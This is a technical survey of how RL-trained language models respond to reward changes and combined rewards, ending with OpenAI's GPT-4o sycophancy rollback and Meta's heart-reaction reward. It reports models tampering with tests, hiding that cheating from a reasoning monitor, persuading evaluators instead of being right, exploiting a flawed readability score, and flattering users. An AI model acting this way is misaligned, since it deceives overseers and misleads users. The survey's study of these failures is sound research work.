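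In one of these experiments, OpenAI trained its o3-mini models on programming tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of cheating attempts rose to nearly 80%. A stronger grader that penalised tampering prevented this. If an honest attempt often fails and a tampered test always passes, cheating earns more reward, so the result can be explained without assuming that honest and cheating policies were tied in reward.

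In a follow-up experiment, the model received a penalty whenever a monitor spotted plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model then passed more tests honestly, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating. Xu sees this as an abrupt switch from open to hidden cheating, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown, so it may have been large.

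Tingchen Fu and colleagues measured how well models follow instructions after training that rewards only correct mathematics. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of its answers that met every constraint in the prompt fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Across four models, that share fell by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Xu's account of incomplete rewards predicts that the share would fall, but a drop of a few points looks more like a gradual decline than a flip.

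Xu also cites Wen and colleagues, who found that after RLHF, human evaluators rated a model's performance 9.4 points higher, while its true performance fell by 1.8 points. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade instead of being right. But the study compares a model before and after training on one reward, so it doesn't show how a slightly different reward would change the result.

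Xu's own experiments come closer to testing the theorem. Xu trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles images and text, on three classes of prompt: safety, human values and general requests. Each class had its own reward model. In the theory, Xu treats the three rewards as one effective reward, a weighted average whose weights depend on the text so far but stay fixed when the rewards change. If no reward model's scores change by more than ε, the average doesn't either, so all the earlier results apply to it.

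| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | Original | Full set |
| Model-2 | Safety reward model slightly modified | Full set |
| Model-3 | Original | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators had found the removed prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large shifts on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data.

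These results suggest that this kind of training is sensitive, but they don't establish that ties are the reason. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but doesn't give its size in reward units, so readers can't calculate how much the policy moved per unit of reward. Model-3 tests a change in the data rather than the reward. Xu also doesn't report repeating a run with a different random seed, which would show how much two models differ when the reward is identical. Two training frameworks did give similar final performance, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the differences.

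The settings made a large response likely. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and at that value a bonus of 0.01 is enough to turn an even split into near-certainty. Xu also used group normalisation with eight answers per prompt, which enlarges small differences in reward. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical tests.

### How quickly training reaches the flip

The theorems describe the best possible policy, but a real run may stop long before reaching it. If one of the two tied answers gets a bonus of 0.01 and there is no KL penalty, the best policy flips completely to that answer. But with the same plain gradient steps that raised an answer from 50% to 62% when the reward gap was 1, the favoured answer needs about 220 steps to reach 73% and about 5,400 to reach 99%. A run of 200 steps would therefore show only a moderate drift.

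Group normalisation removes this protection because it cancels the size of the bonus. In large groups, one step of the same size raises the favoured answer's probability to 73%, and about ten steps raise it to 99%. A policy jump is therefore a much more practical concern under GRPO than under an algorithm that preserves the reward's scale.

The pretrained starting point also limits what a small bonus can do. If the policy writes a certain format once in a million answers, a run of 200 steps with 512 answers per step will probably never sample it. The bonus then has no effect on training, even though the best policy for the new reward may always use that format.

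Xu points out that sampling noise can keep moving a policy among near-tied strategies, because each batch gives a slightly different estimate of which answers are best. Two runs with the same reward may therefore behave differently.

### Measuring the response to a revised reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how far a policy moves when its reward model changes by a known amount. Their forecast uses the covariance between a feature of the answers, such as the number of headers, and the change in reward $\Delta r$:

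$$\text{change in the feature} \;\approx\; \kappa \times \mathrm{Cov}(\text{feature},\, \Delta r).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more headers tend to gain more from the revision than other answers to the same prompt. The coefficient κ is how far the policy moves per unit of covariance. It would be $1/\beta$ at the exact optimum, but early in training it depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

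In the two-answer example, the feature is whether the policy gives the first answer, and its covariance with the bonus is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives the 2.5-point shift in the table. At β = 0.01 the formula predicts a shift of 25 points, close to the true 23, but at β = 0.001 it predicts 250 points, which is impossible. The formula assumes that training responds gently to a change in reward, so the accuracy of its predictions tests that assumption.

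Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters using RLOO at β = 0.005. They retrained its reward model to give more or less reward for four features, which were headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. On the policy's own answers, the edits changed the reward for headers or lists by about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations of the original scores. They trained six starting policies against each of eight edited reward models and one unedited control, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. They finalized all the forecasts before the runs began.

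In six of the eight edits, the forecast explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length. It also predicted the correct direction of change in all 20 cases where its sign was the same for every starting policy. A simpler forecast, based on how much the score drops when a feature is deleted from an answer, explained 50%. The simpler forecast missed most of the change in length because it didn't count the extra reward that longer answers received along with their headers.

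The forecast also worked for ordinary replacements of the reward model. Wang and colleagues switched the policy to three reward models trained on more data and kept κ at its earlier values. The forecast explained 66% of the policy's response to the switch. With GRPO, it explained 75% after they adapted the forecast to group normalisation.

The fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49, while the exact optimum at β = 0.005 implies 200, so after 200 steps the policy had moved about a quarter as far as the linear formula predicts for the optimum. If a κ of 45 applied to the two tied answers, the bonus of 0.01 would raise the first answer's share to about 61%, compared with 88% under the best policy.

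Wang and colleagues varied β in a further 18 runs of 400 steps. Half used a reward model that gave more reward for headers and lists, and half used the unedited control. The change in formatting is the difference between the two groups.

| β | Final change in formatting, relative to the first row | Expected if proportional to 1/β | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 100% | 100% | 42 steps |
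| 0.005 | 81% | 50% | 28 steps |
| 0.01 | 53% | 25% | 17 steps |

The time constant is the number of steps the policy takes to cover 63% of its final change. The initial speed hardly depended on β, which fits the earlier observation that the KL penalty has no gradient at the starting point. The final change depended on β, but less than the formula for the best policy predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that something in the optimisation also restrains the policy, perhaps clipping or finite step sizes. Their best fit adds 0.0065 to β, so at β = 0.005 the policy behaved as if the penalty were more than twice as heavy. In a later test, the best fit added only 0.0029 when the reward for formatting rose, and there was no extra restraint when it fell.

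These results are evidence against the idea that every small revision abruptly changes a trained model's behavior. They don't refute Xu's theorem, because the forecasts are for averages over hundreds of prompts, which could change smoothly even if the policy flipped on some prompts but not others. The experiments also used one small policy and features that a program can count, so a change in something like honesty might be harder to predict.

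Some reward edits changed the policy sharply. Two edits were left out of the main analysis, one that raised the reward for summaries and one that lowered it for headers. By step 200, 48% and 30% of their answers, respectively, hit the length limit. In two other edits that lowered the reward for headers, header use fell two to three times as much as forecast. A later test compared raising and cutting the reward by the same amount, and the policy moved further after the cut in all nine comparisons.

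The likely reason is that the incentive changed as the policy moved. Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance after 400 steps at β = 0.02 and found that it had doubled with the cut and fallen to 68% of its original value with the rise. At β = 0.005, the incentive with the cut had changed sign. The effect of a revision can therefore be small and predictable at first and then grow large, even when no answers are tied.

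A large change in reward can also leave the main result almost unchanged. *MiniOpt* (2026), which trains a model to formulate and solve optimisation problems, first gave 2 for a correct solution, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for an invalid output. Changing these rewards to 2, 0 and −1 left the share of problems solved nearly identical. A correct solution still earned clearly the highest reward, so Xu's theory gives no reason to expect the best policy to switch from correct to wrong solutions. But the policy's choices became less varied throughout training.

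## What happens when several rewards are added together

A developer who wants answers to be correct, short and in the right format usually writes one reward for each aim, multiplies each by a coefficient and adds them up:

$$R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots + w_KR_K.$$

When several rewards are added together, each reward's influence on the policy depends on both its coefficient and how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt, so the coefficients alone don't show which rewards have the most influence.

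### Effective weight

When uncorrelated rewards are added together, the effective weight of each is its coefficient multiplied by its standard deviation among the answers to a prompt. Suppose two such rewards both have a coefficient of 1, and their standard deviations are 5 and 0.5. Their variances add, so the total has a variance of 25 + 0.25 = 25.25. The first reward contributes 100 times as much variance as the second, so ranking the answers by their total is almost the same as ranking them by the first reward alone. The second reward would need a coefficient of 10 to have equal influence.

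Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general case for GRPO with large groups. If each reward already includes its coefficient, its correlation with the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the total. In the example, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.10. If the two rewards conflict even slightly, with a correlation of −0.2, the second figure becomes −0.10. Answers that do well on the second reward then tend to get negative advantages, so training tends to lower a reward that has a positive coefficient. Dr. GRPO has the same problem, because dropping the division by the standard deviation rescales the whole total and leaves these correlations unchanged.

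If the rewards share a meaningful unit, so that a point of one is worth exactly a point of the other, the reward with more at stake should have more influence. But points from a reward model and points from a readability formula do not share a unit.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate using one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability score varied more. When asked for an easily readable Japanese translation, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters instead wrote a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Their method, MO-GRPO, applies group normalisation to each reward separately and then adds the results. The table gives results for the same Llama model translating into Chinese, with GPT-4o-mini comparing its output with the starting model's. The last two columns come from runs with a large penalty for output that isn't Chinese.

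| Training | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Separate normalisation prevented the failure without anyone having to foresee it, but its lead over GRPO shrank from 38.5 points to 2.5 once the penalty had closed the loophole. Most of the damage came from a readability score that accepted English, and the uneven weights determined how strongly the policy exploited that flaw.

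### What a total hides

Adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. Suppose two rewards can each be 0 or 1, and GRPO compares two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are again −1 and +1, although the better answer now succeeds on both aims instead of one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use this example to argue against applying GRPO to a sum. Normalising each reward first gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second. (Their paper prints 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses the other common formula for the standard deviation.)

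A total also hides which aim an answer met. Take four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Advantage, GRPO on the sum | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Separate normalisation ranks A higher because correct answers are rarer than well-formatted ones in this group. If two answers had been correct and only one well formatted, it would have ranked the well-formatted one higher. The method is still effectively a weighted sum, with weights of $1/\sigma_k$ that the algorithm recalculates for every group.

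Liu and colleagues count the distinct advantages each method can produce and treat a higher count as a better signal. That inference seems hasty. If a designer values correctness and format equally, A and B should get the same advantage, and a method that separates them has changed the designer's priorities.

One example in the GDPO paper is wrong as stated. Three answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one aim and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO makes no update. The paper claims that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Each reward's normalised values are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally.

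### GDPO and its results

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, starts with the same step as MO-GRPO and then adds another. It computes the combined advantage as

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{s_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. It then standardises these sums across the whole batch, so that adding a fifth or sixth reward doesn't make the updates larger. Without that last step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

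Their first test was tool calling, in which a model has to choose a software function and fill in its parameters. One reward, either 0 or 1, checked the format. The other ran from −3 to 3 and measured how closely the call matched the correct one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 100 steps with four answers per prompt, and averaged five runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
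| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format.

The third row is surprising because dropping the division helped Wang's household agents, but here the model didn't learn the format at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific explanation is that the format reward had too little effective weight. The starting model got the format right less than 5% of the time, so about 82% of its groups of four would contain no well-formatted answer and provide no training signal for format. In the remaining groups, differences of up to 6 points in the other reward could outweigh a 1-point difference in format. Dividing helps the format reward when the answers are nearly tied on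 correctness, because it enlarges the remaining difference. A single well-formatted answer can then earn an advantage of up to +1.73.

In the second test, three reasoning models were trained to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within the limit. Across five benchmarks, GDPO's models exceeded the limit less often than GRPO's in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in 10 and less accurate in 4, with one tie. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME 2024 with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO's advantage on these hard problems came mostly from avoiding a loss in accuracy.

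In the third experiment, on programming, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks when the rewards were for passing tests and for length. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers were too long.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained an image captioning model with three continuous rewards: the share of a caption's claims that are correct and refer to something a person could point to, the share of a reference caption's details that it covers, and its quality as prose. They point out that totals hide trade-offs between continuous scores too. GRPO treats a caption scoring 0.9 and 0.3 the same as one scoring 0.6 and 0.6. Normalising each reward separately can distinguish these two, but captions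 still tie when their rescaled scores add up to the same total.

On DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness, the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 43.3. Training with each reward normalised separately raised this to 52.0, while training on the plain sum lowered it to 38.0. The captions from the summed run were also less than half as long, at 96 words or tokens against 203. Very short captions avoid mistakes, so the reward for correctness probably dominated the sum.

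*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, which combined a reward for agreement and format with a reward for the model's own confidence. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but peaked early and then drifted down when the rewards were summed before normalisation.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, lists four attempts at normalising rewards separately, none of which beat a baseline that gave side rewards only for correct answers. This is weak evidence against the method, because the account expands the name GDPO differently, one run was unstable or crashed, another ran out of memory, and the logs are only briefly summarised. The account recommends making side rewards depend on correctness, and Liu and colleagues recommend much the same.

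### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Staying under a length limit is much easier than solving a competition problem. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, both algorithms earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Reducing the coefficient on the length reward did not help much. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and the model clearly began to write longer answers only at 0.25.

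Normalisation may explain this for GDPO. Suppose half of a group of sixteen answers are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, is too long. After normalisation, that answer gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length. If the length reward has a coefficient of 0.5, it contributes −1.94, so the total is negative and training discourages a correct answer. With a coefficient of 0.25, it contributes −0.97, and the total is slightly positive.

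A conditional reward works better. Liu and colleagues pay the length reward only if the answer is also correct:

| Answer | Total with independent rewards | Total with conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With independent rewards, a quick wrong guess earns as much as a long correct solution. The conditional version removes that tie and leaves no reason to be brief at the cost of being right. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B were:

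| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, independent rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, independent rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, conditional reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, conditional reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

On AIME, only the model in the last row scores higher than the starting model. The conditional reward did not improve GRPO's average accuracy, although it allowed many more long answers. It also made the coefficient useful again, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, as a designer would expect.

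The general rule is to give reward $r_k$ only when a more important reward $r_l$ reaches some threshold $t$. If $r_l$ is continuous, the total reward can jump at $t$, so a small difference between answers near the threshold can produce a large difference in reward. If $r_k$ rewards length and $r_l$ rewards correctness, the policy also gets no training signal about length on problems it never solves.

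Ye and colleagues give the prose reward only when a caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. Raising the upper limit to three times the reference length increased DCScore from 52.0 to 54.0, but the captions did far worse in head-to-head comparisons with other models' captions. With the upper limit still at three times, removing the lower limit shrank captions from 313 to 80 on the paper's length measure and reduced DCScore from 54.0 to 39.4.

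### A reward that barely varies gets a full share

Separate normalisation has a serious side effect. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and a reward for style differs by only 0.02 between them:

| Answer | Correct | Style | Advantage, GRPO on the sum | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | −1.02 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0.52 | −0.98 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | +0.98 | 0 |
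| D | 1 | 0.52 | +1.02 | +2 |

A wrong answer with slightly better style (B) now gets the same advantage as a correct one (C). Multiplying the style reward by 0.1 before normalising doesn't change this, because normalising divides the factor back out. Multiplying it by 0.1 after normalising gives B an advantage of −0.9 and C an advantage of +0.9.

The difference of 0.02 may be only noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for a single reward that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's estimate of the update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. Cutting the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.02 therefore raises this minimum by a factor of 625. The same algebra applies to each reward that an algorithm normalises separately.

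*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how, when every answer in a group is equally correct, a small length penalty can have a runaway effect under GRPO and drive the policy towards very short answers. Adding the rewards before normalising them gives some protection, because in a group with both right and wrong answers the spread in correctness keeps the denominator large and the penalty small. Normalising each reward separately removes that protection, so a small length penalty is scaled up to full size in every group where lengths differ.

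*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model on questions about images, relies on the small constant in the denominator to guard against near-zero variance. At its usual size, that constant has almost no effect. With a constant of 0.1, however, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.01 would get advantages of about ±0.09, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 would get about ±0.83.

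Another option is to fix each reward's unit before training starts. Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, on a separate set of texts, and used those figures throughout. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO exploited the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a sensible scale matters more than normalising within each group. A fixed unit doesn't magnify trivial differences in style. However, the right unit may differ between kinds of text, which they warn can make training unstable.

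Giving each reward equal influence may also be the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues note that some aims, such as safety and style, shouldn't count equally, and that reward models differ in reliability. Their simulated test with three rewards favours their method. The rewards had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 around much the same underlying quality, so the one with the largest spread was mostly noise and deserved less weight. In a real run, a large spread may just as well mean that more is at stake for that aim.

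In one of the captioning experiments, giving a poor reward a full share did harm. When Ye and colleagues used an older set of reference captions, DCScore fell to 46.8, compared with 51.8 when they left out the reward for matching the reference.

### What CorrGRPO changes

A newer method keeps the sum and changes only what the algorithm divides it by. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. Rewards with large units dominate that sum. They therefore replace each covariance with the correlation $\rho_{lm}$, which has no units:

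$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

With only one reward, the denominator is 1, so the method only subtracts the mean. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which is 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated. Including the same reward twice therefore doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the duplicate has no effect.

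CorrGRPO changes how much each group counts in the batch. In the example with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, GRPO divides the total by 5.02 and CorrGRPO divides it by 1.41, but the first reward still supplies 99% of the variance. Hu and colleagues prove that the two methods' updates for each group have the same direction and differ only in size. A designer whose readability score outweighs accuracy needs a correction like GDPO's, which changes how much each reward counts within a group.

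The formula also implies a risk when rewards conflict. At a correlation of −0.9 the denominator is 0.45, which more than doubles the update, and as the correlation approaches −1 the denominator goes to zero. The advantages can then become very large, unless the two rewards have equal spreads, in which case the numerator goes to zero too.

Hu and colleagues trained programming models with seven rewards, for things like valid syntax, passing all the tests and running quickly. The table shows the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks:

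| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

This is also an outside test of GDPO, and the result is rather disappointing, since GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest size. CorrGRPO led at every size, but when Hu and colleagues added their correlation term to GDPO's final step, the average fell slightly, from 48.9% to 48.2%. That step rescales a whole batch by a single factor, so the term had little to improve.

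The experiments compared CorrGRPO with GRPO alone on tool calling and on agents that must resist malicious instructions. On the paper's own tool-calling test set of 80 examples, the gains were 1.4 to 4.2 points, or about one to three answers. On Agent Security Bench, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose by 1 to 17 points across all three models. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used for training, the combined measure rose from 60% to 90% for the smallest model and fell slightly for the largest.

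The main experiments don't include Dr. GRPO, which would be the most informative comparison. CorrGRPO both stops dividing by the group's standard deviation and introduces correlations, and earlier results suggest that the first change can help by itself.

### Adding log-sigmoid rewards

Older methods tackled the same problem by changing the shape of the rewards before adding them. In a plain sum, a big enough surplus on one aim pays for failure on another. Zihao Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed adding

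$$\sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k - r_{k,\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_{k,\text{ref}}$ is a reference score for the prompt. The sigmoid turns each score into the probability that the answer is good enough on that aim. If the aims are independent, adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the total measures the chance that the answer is good enough on all of them.

Suppose answer A is 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 points below it for harmlessness, and answer B is half a point above on both:

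| Answer | Plain sum | Chance of being helpful enough | Chance of being harmless enough | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 98% | 12% | 12% |
| B | 1 | 62% | 62% | 39% |

A scores higher under the plain sum, and B scores higher under the log-sigmoid sum. Making A more helpful can't change the log-sigmoid ranking, because A's helpfulness term can rise by at most 0.018. The slope of each term is $1-\sigma(r_k - r_{k,\text{ref}})$, which is 0.02 for A's helpfulness and 0.88 for its harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum therefore automatically gives more weight to whichever aim an answer is failing.

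In experiments by Zihao Wang and colleagues, applying a log-sigmoid to each reward before adding them beat a plain sum at making a model both helpful and harmless. In a later comparison by Fu and colleagues, the log-sigmoid version had the best peak of any method but declined badly by the end of training. That comparison used a single reward, so it provides little evidence about combining several. The method also assumes that each reward model's scores are correctly scaled. If one model is overconfident and its scores are twice as spread out as they should be, a failure on its aim lowers the total about twice as much as it should.

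### Constraints with adaptive weights

A designer may find it easier to state an acceptable level of harm than to say how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost, and maximises the first while keeping the average cost below a limit $d$. The training reward is

$$r - \lambda c,$$

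and the algorithm adjusts the weight λ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - d)\big).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the current average cost and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With a limit of 0 and η = 0.1, an average cost of 0.5 raises λ by 0.05 at each step. If the average later falls to −0.2, λ drops by 0.02 per step and the helpfulness reward regains influence.

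Adjusting the cost's weight, λ, during training to keep the cost under a limit makes the unit of the cost much less important. Doubling every cost, along with the limit, halves the λ at which training settles and leaves the final policy the same. But the zero of an ordinary Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so a limit on that score has no fixed meaning. To fix this, Dai and colleagues also had people label each answer as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to give unsafe answers positive scores. Human evaluators rated the resulting 7-billion-parameter model as both more helpful and less harmful than before.

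Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to overoptimisation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They looked for the point at which each reward stops tracking quality, and found that these points depend on how the rewards correlate, so a limit that is safe for one reward alone may not be safe when rewards are combined. They used adaptive weights to keep each reward within its useful range, which improved the final quality. Finding those points requires a trusted measure of quality, which RLHF usually lacks.

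A limit on the average cost also lets low-cost answers offset high-cost ones. If 1% of answers have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −0.3, the average is about −0.1 and the policy satisfies a limit of zero. The log-sigmoid sum is stricter here because it penalises each bad answer separately.

The main experiments on MO-GRPO, GDPO and CorrGRPO don't include either of these older methods. They show that adding raw rewards under GRPO is often a poor baseline, but not whether normalising rewards works better than constraining them.

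## What two changes to production rewards did

Most experiments on combined rewards use small models and short training runs. Companies also change the rewards behind products that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI has published explanations of two such changes that had unexpected results. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users. A year later, OpenAI traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a playful personality.

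### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account of the first case. When OpenAI updates a model, its engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them in one model and then evaluate that model for launch. Training includes reinforcement learning on several rewards, and the company says their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

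The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

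The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why separate tests can miss a combined effect

Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer's total. The reference model gives the two answers equally often, and β = 0.05. These numbers are invented, and every change is modeled as if it were a reward.

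| Changes included | Flattering answer's lead | Best policy's share for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.005% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 0.2% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 12% |
| All three | +0.1 | 88% |

A team that tested each change separately would find flattery in about one answer in 400. When the changes are combined, their effects on the score add up, and the exponential in the best-policy formula multiplies their effects on the odds of flattery. The example contains no pass mark and no error in the scale of any reward.

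OpenAI's account is consistent with this arithmetic, but also with other explanations. The company published no coefficients, no figures for how widely each reward varied, and no ablations, which are runs that leave out one change at a time. The thumbs reward may have had too large a coefficient, or its scores may have varied more than expected, giving it more effective weight than its coefficient implied. The scale may also have been as intended, with users' approval being a poor measure of a good answer. The case therefore doesn't demonstrate a scale error. It also isn't evidence of a discontinuity in the reward or of a policy jump, because OpenAI mentions no thresholds.

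The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that teams examining the update, known internally as HH, concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That points to the thumbs reward more directly than OpenAI's own account does, but the article doesn't give a number either.

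The update can't have been the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version. So the April changes probably strengthened a tendency that was already there.

### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, people seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

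The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because they partly repeated the signal the update had trained on. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the training signal and the tests.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user data were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

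The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and publish known limitations with updates. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether the thumbs reward stayed in use.

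### A comparable experiment with published weights

Meta ran an experiment close to the missing ablation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot receive one. Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

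| Weight on the Love reward | Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily weighted version sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

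Tripling the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly tripled the gain in Love Reactions and quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, but most of the rise in goodbyes had already happened at 0.1. Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking at 0.1, although the rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. Exactly how each measure changes with the weight is uncertain, because they tested only three weights and the 95% interval for the gain in Love Reactions at 0.1 runs from about 1% to 19%.

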